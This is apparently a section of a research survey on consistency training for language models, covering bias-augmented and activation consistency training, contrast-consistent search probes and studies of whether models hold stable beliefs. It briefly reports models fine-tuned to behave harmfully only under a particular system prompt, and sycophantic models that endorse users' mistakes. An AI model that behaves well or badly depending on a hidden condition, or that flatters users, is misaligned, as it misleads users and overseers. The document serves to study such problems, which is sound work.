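An objective that rewards agreement between sampled answers penalises uncertainty as well as inconsistency. Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.6 under each of two wordings of a question. Its probabilities already match, but two sampled answers, one for each wording, agree only 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. They agree every time only if the model always says yes or always says no, and the objective gives both a perfect score.

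Pres and colleagues note that developers can also enforce a rule without changing the model's weights, by discarding answers that break it while the model is running. The filtered system would then be as consistent as a trained one. An interpretationist might say that the model and the filter together have a belief that the model alone lacks.

### Training on the model's own answer

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, use a narrower formula, which covers most methods that developers have tried:

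$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x, \tau_1, \tau_2}\left[ d\left( f_\theta(x, \tau_1), f_\theta(x, \tau_2) \right) \right]$$

The developer chooses two ways of presenting the input $x$ (the perturbations $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$), what should match between them ($f_\theta$), and a measure $d$ of how far apart the two versions are. Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. Training tries to minimize this loss.

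In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the thing that should match is the text of the answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use the model's starting weights to generate the stored clean-prompt answer, $y_{\text{target}}$. Fine-tuning then lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid p_{\text{wrapped}})$$

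where $p_{\text{wrapped}}$ is the cued prompt. The stored answer doesn't change during training, so the objective pulls the cued answer towards the clean one and never the reverse.

Chua and colleagues let the cue favour an option at random because, if it always favoured a wrong one, the model could lower its loss by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests. Its answers would then still depend on the cue. Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user prefers an incorrect answer, which seems to allow the same strategy.

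BCT can preserve a model's uncertainty, unlike an objective that rewards agreement between samples. Chua and colleagues sample the stored answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the model picks option A 60% of the time on a certain kind of clean prompt, about 60% of the stored answers will be A, and the average loss is lowest when the model also picks A 60% of the time on the cued prompts.

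Other methods choose among several answers, which can turn a slight leaning into near certainty. One that Africa and Mani test draws three answers, keeps the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, and trains on it. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, the method keeps a "no" only when all three answers are "no". This happens 6.4% of the time, so about 94% of the training answers are "yes".

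Africa and Mani prove a general result about methods that select the highest-scoring of several candidate answers. If higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to be misaligned (harmful or otherwise unwanted) as lower-scoring ones, the rate of misalignment among selected answers can only stay level or rise as the number of candidates grows. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to be misaligned, the effect reverses. The only property of misalignment the proof uses is that an answer either has it or doesn't, so the result also applies to falsehood. If a model gives a popular misconception a higher probability than the truth, selecting its most confident answers entrenches the misconception.

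### Which answer counts as the model's view

BCT treats the answer to the clean prompt as the one to keep, but the developer decides which prompt is clean. That decision is easy when the cue is a user's guess about a sum, but harder in one of Africa and Mani's examples. The clean prompt asks whether to leave a small emergency fund in a savings account or do something else with it, and the cued prompt adds that the user will take significant risks for higher returns. A financial adviser might reasonably give those two people different answers. Training a model to ignore the addition assumes that a person's attitude to risk should not influence advice about an emergency fund.

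Work on models with two sets of habits also relies on this assumption. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* describes models that researchers had fine-tuned on harmful data under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that described the harmful behaviour. These models could behave well without the system prompt and badly when it returned. The researchers stored the well-behaved answers and trained the models to give them in both conditions. If they had stored the harmful answers instead, the same loss would have rewarded harmful behaviour in both conditions. They chose the well-behaved answers because they wanted a safe model, which is a good reason but not evidence about what the model believed.

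Like Pres and colleagues, Irpan and colleagues deny that consistency training teaches a model new good behaviours. They are right about each individual answer, since the model wrote the target itself, but the pattern across prompts may still be new. A model that answered yes to the bare question about MSG and no to a worried user could already give both answers, but it did not give the same one consistently. If having a belief partly means keeping to the same answer across prompts, training on the model's own words could still create a belief.

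### Matching activity inside the network

Activation consistency training (ACT) doesn't specify an answer. It works on the residual stream, a running total of activations at each token to which every layer adds its contribution. Irpan and colleagues define its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[ \left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \text{sg}\left( h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}}) \right) \right\|^2 \right]$$

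where $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ is the residual stream at token $t$ and layer $l$ when a model with weights $\theta$ reads prompt $p$. The second term uses the starting weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats it as a constant. Training therefore moves the cued activations towards the clean ones and leaves the clean ones as a fixed reference.

The two prompts differ in length, so the developer has to decide which tokens to compare. Irpan and colleagues compare only the longest stretch of identical tokens at the end of both prompts, because early attempts to match every position made the model's behaviour erratic. In their example, the clean prompt is a sum with two options, and the cued prompt adds a sentence before it about what a maths expert usually answers. The loss compares the model's activations over the sum and its options, so it is lowest when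 the model processes them as it would without the added sentence.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues copied activations from the clean prompt into every layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it read the cued prompt. The model then avoided sycophantic answers 86% of the time, up from 49%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model could already produce the activations that led to better answers, but it produced them while reading the clean prompt. The experiment doesn't show that the model also represented the better answer while reading the cued prompt. The revealing hypothesis requires this if training only repaired the readout.

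*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* adds two variants that match other parts of the network. Each layer has an attention stage, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then transforms the information at each token separately. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the activations inside the MLPs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}} = 1 - \text{average over layers and tokens of } \frac{\tilde{h} \cdot h}{\|\tilde{h}\| \, \|h\|}$$

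where $h$ is the activation vector on the clean prompt and $\tilde{h}$ the one on the cued prompt. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the loss depends on their direction but not their length. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares attention weights, the proportions in which each token draws information from the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}} = \text{average over layers, heads and tokens of } \text{JSD}(A_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, A_{\text{wrapped}})$$

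An attention head is one of several units that do this in parallel, each with its own proportions $A$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only if they are identical.

Both variants train a small add-on to the attention weights and leave the MLP weights frozen. Switching off the add-on restores the original model, which serves as the clean reference. If a network stores a fact in its MLP weights, this training cannot erase or rewrite it there and can only change which information reaches the MLPs. The design therefore fits the revealing hypothesis, but it doesn't guarantee that training only reveals existing beliefs, because sending different information through the same MLPs can also produce a combination of activity that never occurred before.

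None of these losses singles out the part of a network's activity that concerns truth. Suppose a cue changes the residual stream in many ways, and the change in how the model represents the safety of MSG makes up 2% of the squared distance. Training could then remove the other 98% without changing that representation.

### Three ways to repair one contradiction

Negation makes the gap between consistency and truth easy to calculate. Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a statement $S$, "MSG is safe", and 0.5 to its negation. The probabilities should add up to 1, so a natural loss is

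$$\left( p(S) + p(\text{not-}S) - 1 \right)^2 = (0.7 + 0.5 - 1)^2 = 0.04$$

The loss is zero whenever the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It is zero at 0.6 and 0.4, at 0.9 and 0.1, and at 0.1 and 0.9, where the model holds the opposite opinion from the second case.

Where training ends up depends on how it updates the two probabilities. Suppose $p(S)$ starts at 0.7 and $p(\text{not-}S)$ at 0.5. If training could adjust them directly, the loss would push both down at the same rate, and they would settle at 0.6 and 0.4, the nearest consistent pair. Pres and colleagues also describe one-sided updates, which hold one answer fixed while the other moves. Holding $p(S)$ fixed gives 0.7 and 0.3, while holding $p(\text{not-}S)$ fixed gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the model no longer leans either way. The choice among these updates has nothing to do with MSG. In a real network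 the result is harder to predict, because training changes weights that affect both probabilities and many others.

Some ways of reaching zero loss are worse than choosing a side badly:

- **Answering "yes" to everything.** This satisfies any rule about paraphrases. Negation rules it out, since a probability of 1 for both $S$ and its negation gives a loss of 1.
- **Giving every statement a probability of 0.5.** This satisfies the negation rule as well.
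- **Avoiding the question.** Pres and colleagues warn of models that become so conservative that they never contradict themselves. A model that tells everyone to consult a doctor is consistent about MSG and much else.
- **Responding to the word "not".** A model that affirms every statement without "not" and denies every statement with it passes every negation test built that way, and it affirms "MSG is poisonous" as readily as "MSG is safe".

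Developers can block most of these. Pres and colleagues suggest training for helpfulness at the same time, or penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Adding paraphrases without "not" to the negation tests would detect a model that responds to the word itself.

Better tests would still leave some answers undetermined. If ten claims are logically independent, so that the truth of one implies nothing about the others, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways to take a side on all ten without contradiction. Only one of them is right about every claim, but a loss that enforced logic perfectly would be zero for all 1,024. The model's starting weights, the other training objectives and the developer's choice of which answers to hold fixed favour one over the others. The revealing hypothesis requires the starting weights to contain an opinion that steers the outcome.

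### Using consistency to search for knowledge

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a related method that applies the negation rule while keeping the model's weights fixed and training only a probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), hoping to find a model's knowledge even when its answers are wrong, without telling the probe which statements are true. They argued that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and that few other features inside a model are likely to share this structure.

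They begin by completing each yes-or-no question both ways. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, $x^+$ and $x^-$. The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every activation of that kind, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe turns each remaining activation into a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe to lower

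$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \left[ p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-)) \right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over the pairs. The first term is the negation loss from the MSG example. The second rewards confidence, because without it the probe could output 0.5 for everything.

| Probe's values for $x^+$ and $x^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
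| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The confidence term rules out the evasive solution but leaves both of the last two rows possible. It also pushes an output of 0.6 towards 1 whether or not the model is in doubt, so the probe's outputs aren't the model's degrees of confidence.

The formula does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever labelling did better on the test questions. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle show which labelling is correct. Suppose a probe has truth and falsehood swapped. It marks "Paris is in France" false, "Rome is in Spain" true, and "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" true. A conjunction with a false part can't be true, so the swapped labelling breaks a rule that the correct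 one follows.

In its first tests, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% over five models and ten sets of questions, against 67.2% for the best method that used the models' own outputs. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the model UnifiedQA by starting its prompts with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of its outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is what one would expect under the revealing hypothesis, if the model still represented the right answers but did not give them.

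### Why arbitrary features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the formula doesn't favour truth. A probe can get the best possible score by tracking any feature $h$ that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, the consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term, $\min\{h, 1 - h\}^2$, is also 0, because either $h$ or $1 - h$ must be 0.

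Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem shows that, for any probe and any set of verdicts, some probe gives exactly those verdicts and scores as well as the original. The new probe keeps the original's numbers where the verdicts already match. Where they differ, it replaces both numbers with one minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term stays the same because it depends only on how far the sum is from 1, which is 0.1 in both cases. The confidence term also stays the same under Farquhar and colleagues' corrected formula, which removes the original formula's bias toward low numbers.

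Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems show such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that they could be simple. A linear probe on real activations probably can't count letters, for example. The researchers therefore ran experiments to test which features CCS and similar methods find in practice.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues took prompts that asked whether a film review was positive and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half of them and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes mostly recovered her opinion instead of the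 review's. They add that these probes may have been detecting something simpler, such as whether the word for Alice's view matched the word at the end.

In another experiment, the prompts explained that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gives a wrong answer when a text is about a company, but they never stated her opinion on the question itself. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer instead of the correct one. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so which answer a probe predicted depended on chance. Other methods that used no labels mostly predicted the correct answer in this experiment.

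The consistency term may not have contributed much even when CCS worked. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed far more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. On this account, CCS finds whatever is most prominent in the activations, and truth happened to be prominent in the original tests. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly notes that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair, but the next most prominent difference may not reflect the knowledge researchers are looking for.

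Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more rules of logic would solve the problem. A model that predicts text well needs to represent the opinions of political groups, believers in superstitions and famous people. Many of those opinions are coherent, so the features that represent them would pass stricter tests too. Their doubt about future methods is a conjecture, and rules about conjunctions do help with the narrower problem of telling true from false when the labels are swapped. But swapped labels are unusually incoherent compared with other alternatives to the truth, such as the beliefs of a well-informed person who is wrong about MSG.

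### From probes to training

The theorems are about probes, which don't change the model they are applied to. If CCS finds Alice's opinion instead of the model's belief, researchers have only misread the model. Consistency training changes the model, so it could make the model answer from a representation of Alice's opinion and give that opinion as its own. An interpretationist could count the opinion as the model's belief if it spread widely enough through what the model said and did. Because consistency doesn't determine which representation is selected, CCS is unreliable for revealing beliefs, and consistency training could install arbitrary ones.

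Consistency training discourages a model from relying on anything the perturbation changes between the two prompts in a pair, but leaves it free to rely on anything they share. If every paraphrase in a training set includes the sentence "Alice thinks MSG is harmful", a model can be perfectly consistent by repeating Alice's opinion. In BCT the cue appears in only one prompt of each pair, so following it no longer lowers the loss. But both prompts have the same subject, and the model can still rely on what it represents about common opinion on that subject. Always reporting that opinion would do as well as reporting the facts.

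A low loss is therefore poor evidence for the revealing hypothesis, though the hypothesis could still be true. Fine-tuning begins with a network that has already learned a great deal, and using an existing representation is probably easier than building an arbitrary one, particularly over a small number of training steps. If the network's representation of the facts about MSG is the most accessible one, consistency training may well bring it out, but the experiments with Alice suggest that researchers shouldn't assume it is.

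### Changing the description or the behaviour

Pres and colleagues extend their framework to what a model says about itself. The consistency function then compares a self-description with the model's behaviour on a range of prompts. Developers can improve the score by changing the description to fit the behaviour (self-descriptive objectives) or the behaviour to fit the description (self-alignment objectives).

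Suppose a model says it never agrees with users just to please them, but endorses a user's mistake in four tests out of ten. A self-descriptive objective trains the model to say that it often gives in to users, while a self-alignment objective trains it to stop giving in. Both objectives use the same consistency function, and both end with zero inconsistency. They differ in whether the developer holds fixed the model's behavior or its description of itself, much as in the case of $S$ and its negation.

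Pres and colleagues give confidence as an example of the first kind. Their function compares a model's stated probability $q$ of answering a question correctly with how often it succeeds over $N$ attempts:

$$\phi_{\text{cal}} = \text{score}\left(q, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right)$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. A model that claims 90% and gets five out of ten right should learn to claim 50%. Unlike the other objectives, this one needs someone to know which answers are correct.

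A self-descriptive objective rewards the model for accuracy, because its description can match or fail to match its behaviour. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, a state can be a belief only if truth is the standard for it, so this objective is a better candidate for producing beliefs than training two answers to agree, though the beliefs would be about the model itself. In the MSG case, a model that answered yes to six wordings out of ten would learn to say that its answers on MSG depend on how people ask. If it had no settled opinion about MSG, that report would be accurate, and the training would not have given it an opinion.

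Under a self-alignment objective, a model might generate the statement that it considers MSG safe and then be trained to answer accordingly. The statement is at best partly true when the model generates it, and training makes it true. Whether training strengthens an existing belief or creates one depends on how the model was disposed to answer beforehand.

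## Whether models have stable beliefs before consistency training

Consistency training can reveal a belief only if the model already has one. Several recent studies bear on whether models have beliefs before this training. The researchers had not put the models through consistency training themselves, but some of the commercial ones may have had something like it, since companies rarely publish their full fine-tuning methods. The results vary a good deal with the kind of proposition.

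### Predicting many choices from one number

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* turns the interpretationist's test of belief, whether attributing the belief helps to predict behaviour, into a measurement. The researchers gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read a transcript of the game, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the social science cases, it read a description of an experiment and had to judge which of two groups would score higher.

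Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, with the answer given as a number, a choice among five ranges, or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient. One of them left out the stakes, and the other twelve described the stakes in three ways that should be equivalent. To set a threshold of 10%, the prompt could say to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. It could say that missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. Or it could offer a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, which is worth taking when the probability of disease $p$ satisfies $9p > 1 - p$, or $p > 0.1$. A model that gives the patient a 15% chance of having the disease should say yes to all three.

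The researchers then suppose that each case has a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the chance of a yes to decision $j$ depends on it as follows:

$$\text{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \, \text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $\text{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$. The constant $\alpha_j$ sets how strong the belief has to be before the model tends to act, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief never makes action less likely. The formula also assumes that the 16 answers are independent once $z$ is fixed, so they can be correlated only through $z$. The researchers estimated the constants on some cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then inferred $z$ from the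 decisions and predicted the likelihood answers.

For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Accuracy was much lower for the weakest models. For the strongest models, the predictions still worked on subjects and ways of stating the stakes that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference, which is evidence against a model having one tendency for judging and an unrelated one for betting.

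Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow a stated threshold. The researchers suggest that, despite this apparent incoherence, such a model may have a single underlying degree of belief that it translates into choices differently depending on how the problem is posed. Similarly, a person who thinks a horse has a good chance of winning may still not bet on it because they dislike gambling.

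Judging the kidney patient is very different from judging whether MSG is safe. The model forms its view of the patient while reading the profile, so a good fit shows that it responds coherently to the evidence it is given. It would have settled whether MSG is safe during pretraining, if at all. The 16 prompts also ask neutral questions, so they don't test loaded wording such as "confirm that this patient is ill", which produces many of the contradictions that consistency training targets. The researchers acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every prediction and still deny that $z$ is a belief.

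A further experiment tested how much a belief depends on the model and how much on the particular conversation. The researchers had two models reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities were still similar across conversations, so the weights determine much of the belief, but part of it depends on the reasoning sampled each time. This matters for BCT because the stored answer includes one sampled line of reasoning, and another sample might have led to a different view.

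### When "not" makes no difference

Models look much less consistent when questions are negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then the same questions with "not" added, using 105,048 examples built from six existing sets of questions about facts, logic and images. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one between 37% and 71% of the time, which is like naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 52% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

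The models appear to have a belief about the capital of Spain, because they repeated the original answer despite an added "not" more often when they were more confident of it. A missing belief would not produce that pattern. Yoon and colleagues traced the computation inside Gemma 3 12B and found that a "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthens units that promote a stock alternative, such as Paris. In one head, the share of attention going to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original. The "not" still had an effect when the model repeated its answer, but the effect was too small to overcome strong support for Madrid. Yoon and colleagues have designed training that strengthens this effect.

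The failures therefore follow a rule unrelated to Spain, and an interpretationist can say the model believes Madrid is Spain's capital but handles negation badly. The test is also odd, because "What is not the capital of Spain?" has millions of correct answers and a model might reasonably read it as a typo. Answering "Madrid" to that question shows less confusion than agreeing with both "MSG is safe" and "MSG is not safe".

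### A verdict in the network that never reaches the answer

A model can also give the same answer to every question and still contain the information it would need to do better. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, 1,200 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did. The other half differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as an added negation or two swapped nouns. The model answered yes to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%.

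Villuri and colleagues then trained a probe on the model's activations. The problems came in 30 logical structures, and the team always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training data. Its AUC was 0.96, meaning that it scores a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Most of the information that makes this look like a hidden belief was already in the model's output scores. Before a model picks a word, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes", and this margin had an AUC of 0.89 without a probe. The margin was 0.39 above the guessing level of 0.5 and the probe was 0.46 above it, so the margin alone gave about five-sixths of the probe's improvement over guessing. In a version of the model with 8 billion weights, the probe's AUC was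 0.989 and the margin's was 0.980, so internal access added almost nothing.

The small model went wrong in turning its margins into answers. A model answers yes when the margin is above zero, and this model's margin was above zero for every problem. Suppose it gives a valid conclusion a margin of 5 and an invalid one a margin of 2. It ranks them correctly but answers yes to both. Subtracting 3 from each margin gives 2 and −1, which makes both answers correct. Villuri and colleagues subtracted a single number, about 2.9, which they estimated from the other logical structures. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, in much the same way. The examples moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and left the order of the problems largely unchanged.

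This is about the most modest meaning of "repairing the readout". It also suggests how wording might produce the six yeses and four noes about MSG. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, Villuri and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the margins moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ranking of the problems changed far less. If each wording of the MSG question shifts the margin by a fixed amount, the model's underlying leaning could be the same in all ten. A developer could check by putting plainly true and plainly false claims into the same ten wordings. If the wordings that draw a no about MSG also lower the margin for "table salt is safe in normal amounts", the wording is causing the noes.

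Shifting the threshold does not fix everything. When Villuri and colleagues told a model with 4 billion weights to answer "B" for yes and "A" for no, its margins were almost perfectly reversed with one order of the options. Adding a constant to the margins cannot correct a reversal.

A high AUC on these problems does not by itself show that the model checked the logic. A probe trained on problems with the premises removed still reached 0.82, presumably because a sentence with a stray negation often sounds implausible. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, this probe's AUC fell to 0.59, while the probe on full problems reached 0.92. So the model checks the logic in some cases, but in others the probe may be detecting plausibility.

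Villuri and colleagues also built a task without the plausibility clue. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model must judge whether a stated final position is correct. The model again answered yes every time, but on paths of four to six steps the linear probe's AUC was only 0.58 and the margin's 0.54, both close to chance. Consistency training on these questions could only build a new ability or make the model's answers agree with each other. The same behaviour thus had different causes in the two tasks, and it took measurements inside the model to tell them apart. Villuri and colleagues tested only artificial tasks and models with at most 8 billion weights, and they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers would change.

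### How steady the support for a correct answer is

The logic problems and the kidney patient cases include the evidence needed to answer them. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge that a model must already have, such as which channel broadcast a television series, as well as mathematical problems. They tested 16 models on 4,411 items, each in its original form and then paraphrased, reformatted, given extra context or translated into another language.

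Their measure uses the activations at the last token of the question, just before the model answers. Changing the language shifts the activations for every fact in a similar way, so they estimate this common shift and remove it. For each fact, they divide the remaining distance between the original and the reworded question by the typical distance between two different facts of the same type, which gives $d$. The stability score is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the median over the kinds of rewording, averaged over the later layers. A score of 1 means that rewording changed nothing beyond the common shift, and 0.5 means that it moved the activations as far as switching to a different fact typically would.

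On factual questions, nine of the 16 models had an average score below 0.5. That is surprisingly low, though activations at that point also carry other information, such as how the model is about to phrase its reply. The score does seem to track something relevant to the answer. Among items that Qwen2.5-7B first answered correctly, the more stable ones stayed correct in 84% of tests with a kind of rewording that Shi and colleagues had left out when computing the score, compared with 66% for the less stable ones. This does not show that instability causes the errors, because rare facts could be both less stable and easier to get wrong. In a separate test, a classifier predicted changed answers using the model, the type of fact and the kind of rewording. Adding the remaining shift as an input improved its AUC by only 1.2 points.

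Larger models did not reliably score higher on stability. Accuracy rose from 78% to 81% between the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, but the stability score fell from 0.55 to 0.48. A model can therefore learn more facts without representing each one more stably.

To test whether these activations affect the answer, Shi and colleagues replaced the activations at the last token of a reworded question with those from the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this restored the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% for activations from a question about a different fact of the same type. In the middle layers, the figures were 38% and 36%. The late activations therefore help determine the answer. But one would expect a model to have already computed its answer by those layers, so the experiment does not show that the late activations reflect a stable belief.

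A more direct test for belief uses the four criteria from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four with probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the model's later behavior. Training the probes on varied data gave a truth direction that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for individual heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, which defines mental states by the role they play.

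Mendozza and Søgaard's results leave room for consistency training to strengthen beliefs a model already has. If a model has a state that tracks truth and affects its behaviour but gives inconsistent values to related sentences, training could make that state more coherent. If belief is a matter of degree, the model would then believe more fully. This depends on the probes being right, however. Earlier probes failed even on negated statements, and *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* argues on conceptual grounds that they would probably not work even if models had beliefs. Mendozza and Søgaard's use of steering and several datasets partly addresses that worry, because a probe that detected a quirk of one dataset should not transfer to the others.

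### A secret that the model never settled on

Every test so far uses questions with a correct answer, so it is hard to separate having a stable view from being good at the task. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct, and tests whether a model's choice stays the same as the conversation grows longer. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics did, but the same models then made more logical errors. Keeping a view and reasoning well about it therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

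Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* and have the model make its own choice. One model secretly picks a number from a list of ten, and another tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copy the conversation so far and ask the first model, in the copy, which number it picked, so the question cannot influence later turns of the real game. A second version uses ten things, such as animals, instead of numbers.

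A model can change its secret without anyone noticing. In Luo and colleagues' example, it switches from the Arctic bear to the panda, and every answer it has given is true of both animals. They count how often the model's reported choice changes from one turn to the next. In the number game, ByteDance's Seed-1.6 had the lowest rate, changing its number on 17% of turns, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed on every turn. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed on 43% of turns, yet the judge, another language model, found no contradictions in its answers. Rates were mostly lower in the version with things, starting at 11%. Almost every conversation contained at least one change. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better.

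The obvious explanation is that the model never chose a secret. Nothing in the conversation records a choice, since the model has agreed not to state it. When someone asks, the model produces a number that fits the answers so far, much as Dennett's customer names a number of beans because the waiter wants one. Even a low rate of change would not prove that the model had made a choice, because a model that always favours the seventh item on a list would report the same item at every turn anyway.

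Luo and colleagues then tried to train the stability in. They took 1,009 conversations without contradictions and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\alpha \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(P^{t}_{\text{probe}} \,\|\, P_{\text{initial}}\right) + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\right]$$

$P_{\text{initial}}$ is the model's probability distribution over the ten options when the researchers first ask for its choice, and $P^{t}_{\text{probe}}$ is its distribution at turn $t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two match. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the model's replies when the researchers ask for its choice. The KL term is effectively consistency training, because nobody tells the model which number to choose and the target is its own earlier answer.

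| Training | Turns on which the choice changed | Games with at least one change | Games with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary term only | 32% | 76% | 14% |
| Divergence term only | 14% | 95% | 100% |
| Both | 14% | 95% | 95% |

The divergence term cut the rate of change by more than half, but nearly every game still had at least one change, and the term did not reduce the contradictions. Luo and colleagues define the last column as the share of games without a violation, but they treat lower scores as better, which makes sense only if the column is the share with a violation. The percentages are consistent with a test of 21 games, so a single game would change them by almost five points.

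The contradictions matter most in this table, because if the model had acquired a secret and was using it, its yes-or-no answers should have agreed with the secret and with one another. Instead, the improvement was in the choice the model reported when asked. That is closer to imitating a commitment than to having one, although counting games with any contradiction could hide a smaller improvement in the yes-or-no answers. With the ordinary term, contradictions became rare, but the reported choice still changed almost as often as before.

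### Known facts, uncertain facts and choices nobody made

When pretraining text repeatedly states a fact, the sensible default is to assume that consistency training reveals the model's belief rather than creates it. A model that names Madrid as the capital of Spain, and still does so when a "not" in the prompt should rule that answer out, hardly needs consistency training to acquire the belief. If the training makes its answers consistent, it most likely changes how the model handles negation or how readily it says yes. The same improvement should then appear on questions about other countries that were not in the consistency training data.

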